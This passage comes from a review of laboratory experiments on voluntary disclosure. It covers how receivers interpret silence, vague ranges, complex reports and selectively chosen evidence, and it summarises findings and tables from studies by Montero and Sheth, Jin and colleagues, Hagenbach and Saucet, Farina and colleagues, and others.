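This is strong evidence against the idea that receivers only need to see disclosure and silence side by side. It is weaker evidence against the broader idea that they fail at contingent thinking, because seeing a 4 doesn't lead receivers to ask what the sender would have done with a 3 or a 2. Montero and Sheth came closer to prompting that question by having receivers state, six times in a session, how often senders disclosed each number from 1 to 5. Guesses fell by about 0.2 points over the 30 rounds but were still too high in the final block. So receivers can consider each number in turn and still guess too high, either because they misjudge how often senders disclose the middle numbers or because they don't apply their answers when they see a blank.

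Some other results do suggest that reasoning is the difficulty. In Montero and Sheth's experiment, receivers took a test of three puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, and they guessed about 0.08 points lower for each puzzle they solved. Sheth likewise found that receivers who solved at least one of these puzzles had more accurate beliefs. But these are comparisons between people, and they don't show which step of the reasoning goes wrong.

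The second number had a clearer effect on senders. They disclosed 16% of their 1s, up from 6%, and 51% of their 2s, up from 29%. Disclosure of 1s and 2s combined rose from 16.5% to 33.4%, while disclosure of 3s, 4s and 5s hardly changed. In theory, the second number should have left disclosure the same or reduced it. Farina and Leccese attribute the increase to how senders expected receivers to guess. Senders expected an average guess of 1.75 for a number hidden next to a visible one, compared with 1.97 when both were hidden and 1.98 in the ordinary game.

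A small change in expectations could matter here because a sender with a 2 who expects a guess of 1.98 has almost nothing to gain or lose by disclosing. But there are reasons to doubt that expectations explain most of the increase:

- Among senders who stated beliefs about both situations, the average difference was only 0.1 points.
- Farina and Leccese compared disclosure decisions while controlling for whether the number was above the guess the sender expected. Senders with two numbers still disclosed about 6 percentage points more often, when the raw difference was about 8.
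- Montero and Sheth's restaurant labels lowered the guess that senders expected by much more, from 2.29 to 1.89, and senders disclosed no more than before.

Senders who disclosed a 2 earned 17 units, but given how receivers actually guessed, they would have earned roughly twice as much by hiding it. Receivers learned more numbers for certain, but their guesses about the hidden ones were further off.

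### A public signal

Outside the laboratory, buyers usually have information besides a seller's silence, such as online reviews that may partly reflect how clean a restaurant is. *When Public Signals Backfire* (Chen and Jin, 2026) studies this situation with a game in which the receiver also sees a public signal correlated with the sender's number.

A fully skeptical receiver would take silence as bad news whatever the signal. A naive receiver learns nothing from silence and relies on the signal, so a favorable signal raises her guess. In the earlier example of partly naive receivers, based on Eyster and Rabin's cursed model with χ = 0.5, receivers guess 2.25 after silence, so a sender with a 3 discloses. If a very favorable signal raises the naive estimate from 3 to 4.6, receivers guess 3.05 even if the correct estimate stays at 1.5, and the sender with a 3 does better by hiding it.

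Chen and Jin's experiment supported this. Senders disclosed less when the signal was more favorable, and receivers' guesses after silence rose toward the signal. According to Renmin University of China's *思想者系列讲座第16期* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Jin about the study, disclosure fell more when the signal was more strongly correlated with the number, and receivers guessed closer to the signal than a rational receiver would. Of all the variations, this one most clearly changed how receivers interpreted silence, but a favorable signal made them less skeptical.

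The signal could even leave receivers knowing less than they would without it. This loss was largest when the signal was moderately correlated with the number. An unrelated signal gives receivers no reason to change their guesses, and a closely correlated one reveals most of what the sender is hiding. A moderately correlated signal, when favorable, makes silence profitable for more senders but is too noisy to replace what they would have disclosed. If a government requires sellers to publish one measure of quality, buyers may therefore end up knowing less about the measures that remain voluntary.

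### Senders who stop reasoning too early

If senders hide numbers because receivers are too generous, disclosure should be complete when receivers make no mistakes. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) tested this in *Information unraveling and limited depth of reasoning* by replacing the receivers with a formula. Six players act as workers whose productivities are 607, 582, 551, 510, 448 and 200, and everyone knows these values. A worker who discloses earns his productivity minus a cost. A silent worker earns the average productivity of all the silent workers, as if employers always knew what silence meant.

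With a disclosure cost of 100, the chain takes five steps. If everyone is silent, each worker earns 483. Only the best worker gains by disclosing, because he or she would earn 607 − 100 = 507, while the second best would earn 482. Once the best worker discloses, a silent worker earns only 458, so the second best should disclose too. This continues until only the worst worker is silent. With a cost of 28, the best three workers gain by disclosing even if nobody else does, and the next two should follow once those three have disclosed.

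Benndorf and colleagues also varied whether players had to predict each other's choices. Every group of six had five minutes to decide, and only the final choices counted. In some groups, players couldn't see the others' choices. In the rest, the screen showed everyone's current choice and what the player would earn from disclosing and from staying silent, so nobody had to think ahead. At the University of Düsseldorf, 264 people each played one of the four versions. The table gives the share of the best five workers who disclosed, which would be 100% in equilibrium.

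| | Cost of 100 | Cost of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Others' choices hidden | 55% | 78% |
| Others' choices visible | 67% | 95% |

In the hardest version, nearly half of the workers who should have disclosed did not, although there was no receiver to fool. The lower cost clearly helped. The evidence that seeing others' choices helped is weaker, because the effect is significant only at the low cost. At the high cost, the rise from 55% to 67% could be chance.

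Benndorf and colleagues explain these results with the level-k model, in which people differ in how many steps ahead they think. In an earlier experiment with a similar game, 82% of players had reasoned at least one step, 45% at least three and 7% five. With these figures, the model correctly predicted the order of the four disclosure rates under most assumptions about players who don't reason at all. It also explains why visible choices are not enough when the cost is high. If the best worker carelessly stays silent, the second best is right to do the same, and so is everyone below him. At the low cost, no single player can stop the chain of disclosure this way.

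The visible choices came with the payoffs already calculated, so players didn't have to do the arithmetic or predict the choices. Some of the improvement may have come from not having to do the arithmetic.

These rates don't apply directly to the number game, where disclosure is free and a sender needs to predict only the receiver's guess. But senders make mistakes there too. In Montero and Sheth's control group, senders hid 37% of their 3s and 16% of their 4s. A disclosed 3 earned the sender 57 points, while a hidden 3 earned at most 28 on average, given how receivers guessed. Many of these senders acted against their own expectations. In each version of the experiment, senders hid about a quarter of the numbers that were higher than the guess they expected.

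Receivers noticed that something was odd. One wrote in the chat that "either this guy keeps getting low numbers or he is a moron". If senders in the control group had disclosed every 3, 4 and 5, the numbers they withheld would have averaged 1.50 instead of 1.96. The receivers' average guess of 2.26 would then have covered 49% of the needed correction instead of 71%. Part of the apparent skepticism in these experiments is therefore due to senders who hid numbers they should have shown.

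## Vague statements, complicated reports and unwelcome conclusions

In every game so far, the sender showed an exact number or left a blank. Outside the laboratory, he can often send a vague or complicated message instead. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) gives the example of a college that ranks tenth and calls itself a "top 10 college". The claim is true, but a reader may well assume the college ranks higher than tenth. A lender can also disclose every fee in a contract that few borrowers manage to read. In both cases the receiver gets a message, so she may not notice that anything is missing.

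### True but vague ranges

Deversi and colleagues had 158 people in Munich play a game with numbers from 0 to 5. Players kept the same role for 15 rounds and got feedback after each one. As before, senders wanted a high guess and receivers an accurate one. In the precise version, senders could show their exact number or stay silent. In the flexible version, they could also give any range that contained it.

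Suppose a sender with a 2 says that his number is between 2 and 5. A naive receiver treats the four numbers as equally likely and guesses 3.5. A skeptical receiver reasons that a sender with a 3 could have made a better impression by saying "between 3 and 5", and that senders with a 4 or a 5 could have done better still. Only a sender with a 2 has a reason to choose this range, so the skeptical receiver guesses 2. Grossman's buyer likewise takes "at least six" apples to mean exactly six.

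Now suppose that ranges are forbidden and that senders with a 0, 1 or 2 all stay silent. If the number is 2, the naive receiver guesses 2.5, which is half a point too high instead of a point and a half. The skeptical receiver does worse than before, because she can no longer tell the three silent senders apart and guesses 1, which is a point too low.

A ban on vague ranges therefore helps naive receivers and can hurt skeptical ones. Deversi and colleagues prove that it improves average accuracy however many receivers are skeptical. In this game, when senders can use ranges, naive receivers are off by 1.25 points on average and skeptical receivers are always right. When senders can't use ranges, and those with a 0 or a 1 stay silent, the average error is 0.67 for naive receivers and 0.17 for skeptical ones. With these errors, the ban would make guesses less accurate overall only if fewer than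 about 22% of receivers were naive. But if fewer than 25% are naive, the average guess after silence falls below 1, so senders with a 1 disclose it. Only senders with a 0 then stay silent, and skeptical receivers are always right again.

Senders used vagueness much as the theory predicts. Senders with a 2, 3 or 4 most often gave a range from their own number up to 5. Those with a 1 more often said nothing, perhaps because "between 1 and 5" is hardly better than silence. Overall, senders sent some message in 75% of rounds in the flexible version and in 52% in the precise version.

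Receivers' guesses about ranges clustered at the bottom of the range and exactly in the middle, as they would if some people were skeptical and others fully naive. Deversi and colleagues measured each guess by its position in the range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, so that they could compare ranges of different widths. They treated silence as the range from 0 to 5.

| | Naive guess | Average guess | Average true position | Share of the needed correction |
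|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges allowed | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 68% |
| Exact number or silence | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 68% |

Receivers were thus no more gullible about ranges than about silence. The shares are also close to the 73% that receivers with feedback reached in the first 15 rounds of the original number game. Ranges are still more useful to senders than silence. Even a naive receiver guesses 2.5 after silence, so staying silent can't help a sender with a 4, but reporting "4 or 5" leads a naive receiver to guess 4.5.

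The experiment gives only partial support for banning ranges. Precise language lowered receivers' average error by 0.06 points, which could easily be chance. Deversi and colleagues attribute this weak result to a few strange decisions by senders. In 12 of the 1,185 rounds, a sender with a 5 stayed silent, which caused a very large error, and 11 of these rounds were in the precise version. When they kept only the 70% of rounds in which the sender followed the theory, precise language lowered the average error by 0.16 points, a statistically significant difference. This finding is more tentative because they chose the restriction after seeing the data, though the restriction makes sense if the ban is meant for professional marketers, who would be unlikely to hide a top result.

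There is better evidence that naive receivers benefit from precise language. Deversi and colleagues classed 43% of receivers as naive because they guessed the exact midpoint in at least 15% of the rounds that required an inference. This low threshold probably includes some people who were only occasionally naive. Precise language lowered the naive group's average error by 0.25 points. The skeptical group's error rose by 0.14 points, which could be due to chance. Feedback helped in both versions. Where ranges were allowed, the average guess fell from 32% of the way up the range in the first five rounds to 19% in the last five, which was still too high.

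Some organizations already require precise claims without requiring disclosure. Stiftung Warentest, Germany's main product tester, lets a manufacturer advertise a grade such as "very good" only if it also gives the exact mark. As Deversi and colleagues point out, a rule like this can be easier to enforce than compulsory disclosure. A regulator can see a vague claim, but may not be able to tell whether a silent firm is hiding information or doesn't have it.

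### Reports that are hard to read

Compulsory disclosure rules out silence, but the sender may still be able to make the answer hard to find. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) adapted their number game to study this in *Complex Disclosure*. The 294 players, all aged 25 or under, played 30 rounds at the same Harvard laboratory, with numbers from 1 to 10. They switched roles at random and got feedback after every round.

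The sender had to report his secret number truthfully, but he chose how many entries the report would have, from 1 to 20. In a report with one entry, the receiver saw the number itself. For a longer report, the computer filled the entries with whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. A 3 might appear as 7, −9 and 5, or as a table of 20 numbers. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number.

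A receiver who never makes mistakes in addition learns the secret number however long the report is. For anyone else, the length is a clue. A sender with a 10 wants the receiver to get the sum right, so he should keep his report short, and the usual chain of reasoning then applies to the sender with a 9, and so on down. In equilibrium, every sender with more than a 1 reports simply. The senders in the experiment did nothing of the kind:

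| Secret number | Reports with 15 or more entries | Reports with 5 or fewer entries | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 14% | 2.18 |
| 3 | 62% | 19% | 3.40 |
| 5 | 39% | 34% | 5.17 |
| 7 | 20% | 58% | 6.89 |
| 10 | 9% | 80% | 9.60 |

Receivers mostly added correctly, and their median guess was right for every secret number, but their mistakes helped senders with low numbers. When a report had 20 entries, receivers guessed 4.11 on average, while the true average was 3.46. In about a tenth of these cases, the receiver ran out of time and the computer entered a random guess. Excluding those cases reduces the overestimate from 0.66 points to 0.48.

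The share of the needed correction can't be used here, because a receiver who gets the sum right has nothing to correct. Receivers' beliefs about senders are more informative. After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked players what the secret number had been, on average, when a report had 16 to 20 entries. The average answer was 2.5, whereas the true figure was 3.6 and receivers' guesses during the game had averaged 4.2. Only 12.6% of players gave an answer above the true figure. The experimenters didn't pay for accuracy, so the answers may be rough, but most players evidently knew that a long report was a sign of a low number, and if anything they thought the number was lower than it was.

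Jin and colleagues suggest that receivers failed to use this knowledge because they trusted their arithmetic too much. Suppose a receiver hurriedly adds up 20 entries and gets 7. Few senders with a 7 write such long reports, so she should suspect she made a mistake and consider a lower guess. But if she is sure of her sum, she will guess 7.

To measure this kind of overconfidence, the researchers gave 160 of the players a test with four sums of 20 entries each. About 64% got at least three right, while 73% thought they had. A third overestimated their own score, but players' estimates of others' scores were accurate on average. In the game, players guessed too high by a larger margin if they overestimated their own score more or were more naive about why senders wrote long reports.

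Jin and colleagues then used the errors from the test to predict how receivers would respond to long reports under different assumptions. The table gives the average difference between the guess and the true number.

| | Low numbers | Middle numbers | High numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual guesses | +0.77 | +0.10 | −0.89 |
| Predicted, no bias | +0.71 | −0.18 | −1.66 |
| Predicted, 12.6% of receivers naive | +0.73 | −0.15 | −1.55 |
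| Predicted, overconfident receivers | +0.75 | +0.02 | −0.90 |

Overconfidence clearly improves the model's fit, and naivety adds little. But for low numbers, the prediction without either bias is close to the actual result. Any wrong guess about a 1 is too high, so receivers who sometimes add wrongly or guess at random will overestimate low numbers on average. Senders with the worst numbers could therefore benefit from long reports even if receivers reasoned well. Overconfidence matters more for senders with middle numbers. Without it, receivers would guess too low when a 5 came in a long report, giving a sender with a 5 a reason to keep his report simple.

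If the main difficulty is arithmetic, telling receivers how senders behave should help only a little. Jin and colleagues gave 70 players a second test in which the sums followed the same distribution as the long reports in their session, and told them that distribution. The players still overestimated 1s by 0.95 points, compared with 1.33 in the game, and 2s by 0.82, compared with 1.27. The test was too small to show whether the improvement was real or due to chance.

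Feedback, which had made receivers almost fully skeptical of silence, was less effective with long reports. Among receivers who answered in time, the average error on these reports fell from 1.02 points in the first ten rounds to 0.75 in the last ten. Feedback probably doesn't make people much better at adding 20 numbers in a minute. Senders also learned, lengthening their average report for a 1 from 14.5 entries to 16.0 and shortening it for a 10 from 5.8 to 2.5. Jin and colleagues conclude that a rule requiring simple disclosure can matter as much as one requiring truthful disclosure.

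### When the skeptical reading is unwelcome

The receivers in these games were paid for accuracy but had no other reason to care what the number was. A patient reading about her own treatment, or an investor reading about a company she already owns, would usually prefer one answer to another. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2022; final version 2025) tested whether such preferences change how people interpret vague messages.

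They recruited 464 people, mostly students in Berlin, who took part from their own computers. Everyone first took an intelligence test of 15 visual puzzles. Half then became receivers, who guessed a rank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) in each of ten rounds, without feedback. Some receivers guessed their own rank on the test compared with four people drawn at random from an earlier group of 99. Others guessed a neutral rank, which the computer produced by comparing randomly drawn numbers. The sender knew the rank and could report any range that contained it.

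Hagenbach and Saucet also varied what the sender wanted. Some senders earned more when the receiver guessed a number close to 5, and others when she guessed a number close to 1. A sender who wants a guess close to 5 would leave the 2 out of the message "between 2 and 4" if he could, so a skeptical receiver concludes that she came second. If the sender wants a guess close to 1, the same reasoning implies that she came fourth. The same message can be good or bad news about her intelligence, depending on the sender's motive. The senders saw only a "secret number" and didn't know whether it meant anything to the receiver, so they couldn't be tactful or cruel, and the receivers knew this.

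Hagenbach and Saucet had about 50 receivers in each of the four versions after excluding 16 because of computer faults and another 16 whose guesses mostly contradicted the messages. When a message gave a range, they scored the receiver's guess from 0 to 1, with 1 at the skeptical end of the range and 0 at the opposite end.

| Skeptical reading | Neutral rank | Own test rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
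| Best rank in the range | 0.64 | 0.69 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Worst rank in the range | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 (p = 0.005) |

Receivers were less skeptical when skepticism meant believing that they had done badly. Their average skepticism score was 0.5, the middle of the range, which means that on average they made no allowance for the sender's motive. The drop of 0.11 is about as large as the gap in skepticism between two people whose test scores differ by five puzzles. In an earlier draft, Hagenbach and Saucet calculated that not making the fully skeptical guess lost receivers €1.35 a game when the skeptical reading was unflattering and €1.19 in the matching neutral version, out of a maximum of €5.

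Skepticism did not clearly rise when the conclusion was flattering, but the experiment doesn't rule out an effect. The true effect could be anything from a small fall to a rise of about 0.15.

Confidence could produce a similar pattern. A receiver who honestly thinks she did well on the test has some reason to doubt that she came last, whatever the sender wants. Hagenbach and Saucet asked everyone right after the test how they thought they had done. When they left out the most confident receivers, the rest were still significantly less skeptical about their own bad ranks than about neutral ones. But confidence does seem to matter. In the earlier draft, receivers with a higher opinion of their performance were less skeptical when skepticism led to an unflattering conclusion and more skeptical when it led to a flattering one. The drop of 0.11 may therefore reflect some honest confidence as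 well as wishful thinking.

Hagenbach and Saucet also report that skepticism was lowest when the skeptical reading was fourth or fifth place, and higher when it was second or third. But the ranges that pointed to fourth or fifth place were also wider on average. Receivers have to rule out more numbers to interpret a wide range skeptically, and they may have found that harder whether or not the conclusion was unwelcome. The comparison with neutral ranks is better evidence, and Hagenbach and Saucet registered their prediction about it before running the experiment.

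### Two ways to avoid bad news

In the published version, Hagenbach and Saucet propose two models of how receivers might form their beliefs. In the first, the receiver makes the skeptical inference and then changes her belief to one she likes better. In the second, she reasons in steps, and how many she takes depends on the conclusion they are leading to.

Suppose the message is "between 1 and 5" and the sender wants a guess close to 1. In the first model, the receiver works out that she probably came last, finds this unpleasant and guesses that she came third. In the second, she reasons that if she had come first, the sender would have said so, and then that if she had come second, he would have said "1 or 2". Each step rules out the best remaining rank, so the conclusion keeps getting worse, and she stops sooner than she would if the number meant nothing to her.

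The second model readily accounts for the lack of a clear rise in skepticism. When each step brings better news, the receiver has reason to continue, but only as far as her ability allows. Hagenbach and Saucet suggest that receivers with neutral ranks had already reached that limit. The first model requires another source of error, because receivers with neutral ranks also stopped well short of full skepticism, even though they had no unpleasant belief to adjust.

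Hagenbach and Saucet counted how many numbers a receiver must have ruled out to make each guess. When the sender wanted a guess close to 1, 54% of receivers with neutral ranks made at least one guess that required ruling out three or more numbers, compared with 19% of those guessing their own rank. Receivers in the second group may have stopped reasoning early, or they may have reasoned further and then talked themselves out of the answer. The guesses alone can't distinguish the two, because a receiver who reasoned all the way to fifth place and then told herself that she was probably third would make the same guess as one who stopped at third.

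The difference would matter to an organization that relies on people to review projects they hope will succeed. None of these experiments involved such a review, so this example is an extrapolation. A manager who argued for a new computer system might read that it is "between 60% and 90% complete". The project team wants to look good, so the skeptical reading is 60%. If she behaves like the receivers in Berlin, her estimate will be higher than that of a colleague with no stake in the project. A shift of 0.11 on Hagenbach and Saucet's scale would be about three percentage points here.

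The effect on a real manager could be smaller than in the experiment, because people may care less about a project than about their own intelligence, and because a manager can ask the team for the exact figure, which the receivers in the experiment could not do. It could also be larger, because the team probably knows what she hopes to hear and can word its report accordingly, while the senders in Berlin did not know what their numbers meant to anyone. The experiment also gives little reason to expect that a rival who wants the project to fail would read the report more skeptically than a neutral colleague.

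If the manager stops reasoning early, writing down what the team would have reported had the system been 70% or 80% complete might help her. If she reaches the conclusion and then talks herself out of it, writing this down will do little, and someone without a stake should read the report instead. Requiring the team to give a single figure would help in either case, because she would have nothing to infer.

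## Senders who choose the best of many facts: the urn experiment

Even an exact figure can mislead if the sender picked it from many. A firm that ran fifty customer surveys can publish the best one, and a job candidate can send the warmest of ten references. The reader sees a true, precise statement, with no visible gap like the blank screen in the number game. To interpret it correctly, she has to consider what else the sender could have shown.

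Milgrom described this case in theory in 1981. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 414 students at Columbia University and NYU. The sender could conceal facts in some versions of the game and select among them in others, so the results show which misleads receivers more.

### The urn and the six treatments

An urn is either red or yellow, with equal probability. Both urns hold balls lettered A, B, C and D, but in different proportions:

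| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red urn | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow urn | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The computer draws N balls, putting each one back before drawing the next. The sender sees the color of the urn and the letters on all N balls, and may show the receiver up to K of them. The receiver then states how likely she thinks the urn is to be red. The sender earns more the higher her answer, whatever the color. The receiver has a better chance of winning 100 points, worth 90 cents, the more accurate her answer is. The rule that sets this chance makes it best for her to state what she believes.

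K was 1 or 3, and N was K, 10 or 50, which makes six treatments. Each student took part in one treatment and kept the same role for 30 rounds, with a new partner each round. Everyone knew K and N. After every round, both players saw the color of the urn, all the balls the sender could have shown, the balls he did show, the receiver's guess and the payoffs.

When N equals K, the sender can conceal a bad ball but has no better one to put in its place. When N is larger, he can fill his message with good balls. Either way, he can't prove the color, because both urns contain every letter. Unlike in the number game, then, the receiver doesn't learn the truth for certain, even in theory. In Farina and colleagues' benchmark equilibrium, the sender shows his K best balls whatever the color. If one of these is a D, showing it makes no difference, because the receiver assumes that a missing ball is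 a D.

### What a single A is worth

Suppose the receiver sees an A. If the sender had only that ball, the chance that the urn is red is 45 ÷ (45 + 10), or 82%. A naive receiver gives this answer however many balls the sender had.

With ten balls and a sender who always shows his best, the receiver sees an A whenever there is at least one among the ten. A red urn yields at least one A 99.7% of the time, and a yellow urn 65% of the time. The chance of red is now 99.7 ÷ (99.7 + 65.1), or 60%. In general:

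**chance of red after an A = (1 − 0.55^N) ÷ [(1 − 0.55^N) + (1 − 0.9^N)]**

With 50 balls, even a yellow urn yields an A 99.5% of the time. The A then says almost nothing about the color, and the correct answer is 50%, the same as before the receiver saw anything. The same calculation for a message of three As gives the second row of this table:

| Chance that the urn is red | N equal to K | N = 10 | N = 50 |
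|---|---|---|---|
| After one A (K = 1) | 82% | 60% | 50% |
| After three As (K = 3) | 99% | 93% | 53% |

Three As are still strong evidence when the sender had ten balls, because ten draws from a yellow urn include three or more As only 7% of the time. With 50 draws, this rises to 89%.

Selection can also make a message more informative. If a single ball is drawn at random and is a B, the chance that the urn is red is 56%. But if the B is the best of ten balls, none of the ten was an A. That almost never happens with a red urn, so the chance of red is below 1%. A larger pool makes a good message weaker evidence for red and a mediocre message stronger evidence against it. With K = 3, the second effect is strong enough that, in theory, a receiver learns more from the best three of ten balls than from three balls drawn at random.

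### How far receivers discounted selected evidence

Farina and colleagues base their analysis on the last 15 rounds, after players had had time to learn. Most senders were selecting much as the theory predicts. They showed about two thirds of the balls they were allowed to show when N equaled K, and at least 95% when N was larger, mostly good ones. If an A counts as 4 points and a D or a missing ball as 1, the average message with K = 1 was worth 2.3 points when N was 1 and 3.6 when N was 10 or 50.

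Receivers took account of this, but not enough. After seeing a single A, they put the chance of red at 82% on average when N was 1, which is exactly right for a ball drawn at random. When N was 50, they put it at 64%. A naive receiver would have stayed at 82%, and a receiver who expected every sender to show his best ball would have said 50%.

The fair standard is again the best response to what senders actually did. Farina and colleagues calculated it by checking how often the urn was red when senders sent each message. They then estimated how much lower receivers' guesses were for equally good messages when N was 10 or 50 than when it equaled K, and how much lower the best guesses were. Dividing one drop by the other gives the share of the needed correction:

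| Balls shown and available | Drop in receivers' guesses | Drop in the best guess | Share of the needed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 18.7 points | 29.2 points | 64% |
| 1 of 50 | 17.0 points | 25.8 points | 66% |
| 3 of 10 | 24.7 points | 30.9 points | 80% |
| 3 of 50 | 28.2 points | 43.1 points | 65% |

These shares are calculated from what receivers guessed when selection was impossible, whereas those for the number game start from the guess of a hypothetical naive receiver. Receivers' guesses without selection were somewhat too high on average, so the shares measure how well receivers adjusted for selection, not how accurate they were overall.

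Receivers also gave too little weight to K. With ten balls available, a message of three balls is less selected than a message of one, so receivers should have guessed about 18 points higher for the same average letter. They guessed only 8 points higher. When the letters in a message improved, their guesses rose only about 80% as much as they should have. This last mistake is unrelated to selection and looks like a general reluctance to move far in response to evidence. It accounts for some of the excess optimism about weak messages.

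### Silence compared with selection

Some treatments allowed only concealment, so Farina and colleagues could compare receivers' errors about silence with their errors about selected evidence, on the same scale and with the same kind of player. The table shows by how many percentage points the average guess was too high.

| | K = 1 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Every available ball shown (N equal to K) | 5.0 | −3.3 (could be chance) |
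| Nothing shown (N equal to K) | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| K balls shown, N = 10 | 11.6 | 4.7 (could be chance) |
| K balls shown, N = 50 | 10.1 | 11.3 |

Farina and colleagues conclude that receivers make errors of similar size about selected facts and about silence. The exception is the best three facts of ten, which receivers judged significantly more accurately than silence, although the figure of 14.6 comes from only 39 messages.

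The errors are also similar relative to the size of the correction receivers needed to make. If senders with one ball concealed only Ds, the right guess after silence would be 18%. A naive receiver would stay at 50%, 32 points too high. Receivers were 9.9 points too high, so by that rough standard they had made about 70% of the correction, close to the shares for selected evidence.

The games differed in how often receivers faced each problem. In the game with one ball, senders stayed silent in about a third of rounds. In the four treatments with selection, they sent an empty message in only 17 of 2,070 rounds, and nearly all their other messages consisted of balls they had picked. Averaged over all messages, guesses were 5 to 7 points too high when N equaled K and 10 to 12 points too high in three of the four treatments with selection. In the fourth, where senders could show the best three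 of ten balls, guesses were only 5 points too high.

Farina and colleagues suggest that both errors occur because some receivers are fully skeptical about both silence and selected balls, while the rest are fully naive about both. If the proportion of naive receivers is the same in every treatment, the model roughly reproduces the pattern in the data. Under this model, the shares above imply that about a third of receivers are naive in most treatments, though these averages can't show whether people really divide this sharply.

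### Senders who avoid misleading

Farina and colleagues sorted senders by how far their messages fell short of the best they could have sent, separately for red and yellow urns. In every treatment, a minority of senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but not when it was yellow. With a yellow urn, they often showed their worst balls instead.

Farina and colleagues call these senders deception averse. The rules stop anyone from lying, but a sender with a yellow urn can still use a true A to make the receiver think the urn is red, and these senders mostly refused to. Refusing lowered their earnings. With three balls shown out of 50, they made up 17% of senders and earned 51 points a round, compared with 65 for senders who stayed close to the benchmark strategy. With three out of ten, they made up 9% and earned 32 points, compared with 60. A sender who wanted to help the receiver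 would behave the same way, so the name goes slightly beyond the evidence.

Such people would have been hard to spot in the number game, because a sender who wants to be honest shows his number, and in theory a selfish sender does too.

Deception-averse senders give receivers a reason to be less skeptical. Suppose senders have 50 balls and may show one, and one sender in five never shows an A from a yellow urn. Receivers then see an A nearly every time the urn is red, but only about 80% of the time when it is yellow. The chance of red after an A is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.8), or 56%, instead of 50%. Farina and colleagues estimate that the best guess in the data was similar, at about 55%. Receivers guessed 64% on average, so they made 56% of the needed correction if the correct guess is the theory's 50%, and two thirds of it if the correct guess is 55%.

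These senders also make other letters very informative. With 50 balls, almost every sender has an A to show, so a sender who shows a C has probably chosen not to mislead, and the urn is almost certainly yellow.

### How much receivers learned

Guesses can be right on average and still be useless if they are no higher for red urns than for yellow ones. Farina and colleagues therefore also measured the correlation between receivers' guesses and the color of the urn, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if the guesses match the color perfectly. The middle column below gives the correlation receivers would have achieved by always making the best guess.

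| Balls shown and available | Theory | Best guesses | Actual guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 of 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 of 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

When senders chose up to three balls from 50, the correlation was only 0.15. Their receivers knew less about the urn than those whose sender had a single ball and could only show it or hide it. Most of the fall from 0.59 happened because the messages contained less information, since the correlation for the best possible guesses fell from 0.73 to 0.39, but receivers also made poorer use of the information they had. With 50 balls, the theory predicts correlations of just 0.06 when senders can show one ball and 0.22 when they can show three. The messages were more informative than that, mainly because some senders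 were averse to deception. But when senders could show three balls, receivers used so little of the extra information that their correlation was below the predicted 0.22.

One possible remedy for selection is to demand more evidence, as when a recruiter asks for two letters of recommendation instead of one. Farina and colleagues, who give this example, write that raising K, the number of items shown, always benefits the receiver. This holds in their theory but only partly in their data. With ten balls available, showing three instead of one raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62. With 50 available, it fell from 0.23 to 0.15, a difference that could be chance. A few more letters may therefore help the recruiter a great deal if the candidate has ten to choose from, but hardly at all if he has fifty.

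Requiring senders to show K balls would do little about selection, because they nearly always show that many already. Concealment is common in the game with one ball, but even there, compulsory disclosure raises the correlation from 0.32 to at most 0.34 in Farina and colleagues' simulation.

### Why feedback was not enough

All these errors come from players who had already received at least 15 rounds of feedback. In the original number game, feedback nearly eliminated receivers' errors about silence. Receivers in the urn experiment got the same feedback about silence, but their errors about it were as large as their errors about selection. The difference between the two experiments is therefore probably due more to the urn than to selection being harder to learn about.

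A receiver in the number game who guesses 3 and then sees a 1 knows that her guess was too high. In the urn experiment, a receiver who says there is a 64% chance of red learns very little from seeing a yellow urn, because yellow urns should turn up 36% of the time even if she is right. To discover that the true chance is 55%, she has to keep count over many rounds. Even if she saw an A in all 30 rounds, the proportion of red urns would typically differ from the true chance by about nine percentage points through luck, which is the size of the error she is trying to detect.

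Unlike real audiences, she saw all 50 balls after each round. It must have been obvious that the sender had picked an A from a pile of worse letters, but turning that observation into a number is harder. Farina and colleagues report that receivers in many treatments became more skeptical as the session went on, so more rounds might have helped, though senders also became more selective over the same period.

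### Choosing where to look

A sender can also select before the evidence exists, by choosing where to collect it. Degan, Li and Xie (2019) give a real example in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, taken from Allcott (2015). The sponsoring company chose the first ten trial sites for Opower, an American energy-saving program, and the results there significantly overstated the program's average effect at the next 101 sites.

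In Degan and colleagues' experiment, a project consists of two bins, each equally likely to be red or blue. A red bin is worth 50 points and a blue one nothing. One player, the researcher, opens a bin for both players to see. The other, the evaluator, then either implements the project and receives its value, or keeps a fixed sum of 10, 40 or 70 points. The researcher earns money only if the evaluator implements the project. In the first 30 rounds, the researcher chose which bin to open without seeing either color. In the next 30, the researcher privately saw the color of one bin before choosing.

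A researcher who has looked in a bin should open it if it is red, and open the other one if it is blue. Human researchers did so 84% of the time. If they always did, the project would be worth 67 points on average when the open bin is red, compared with 75 after a blind choice. An open blue bin would mean that both bins were blue and the project was worth nothing, compared with 25 points after a blind choice. A skeptical evaluator should therefore switch from implementing the project to keeping her points in two cases: when she sees red and could keep 70, and when she sees blue and could keep 10. The table shows how often evaluators implemented the project in these cases. It includes a separate group of 18 who faced a computer that always followed the strategy.

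| | Blind choice | Choice after a look |
|---|---|---|
| Red bin, 70 points to keep, human researcher | 51% | 46% |
| Red bin, 70 points to keep, computer | 65% | 46% |
| Blue bin, 10 points to keep, human researcher | 60% | 43% |
| Blue bin, 10 points to keep, computer | 88% | 37% |

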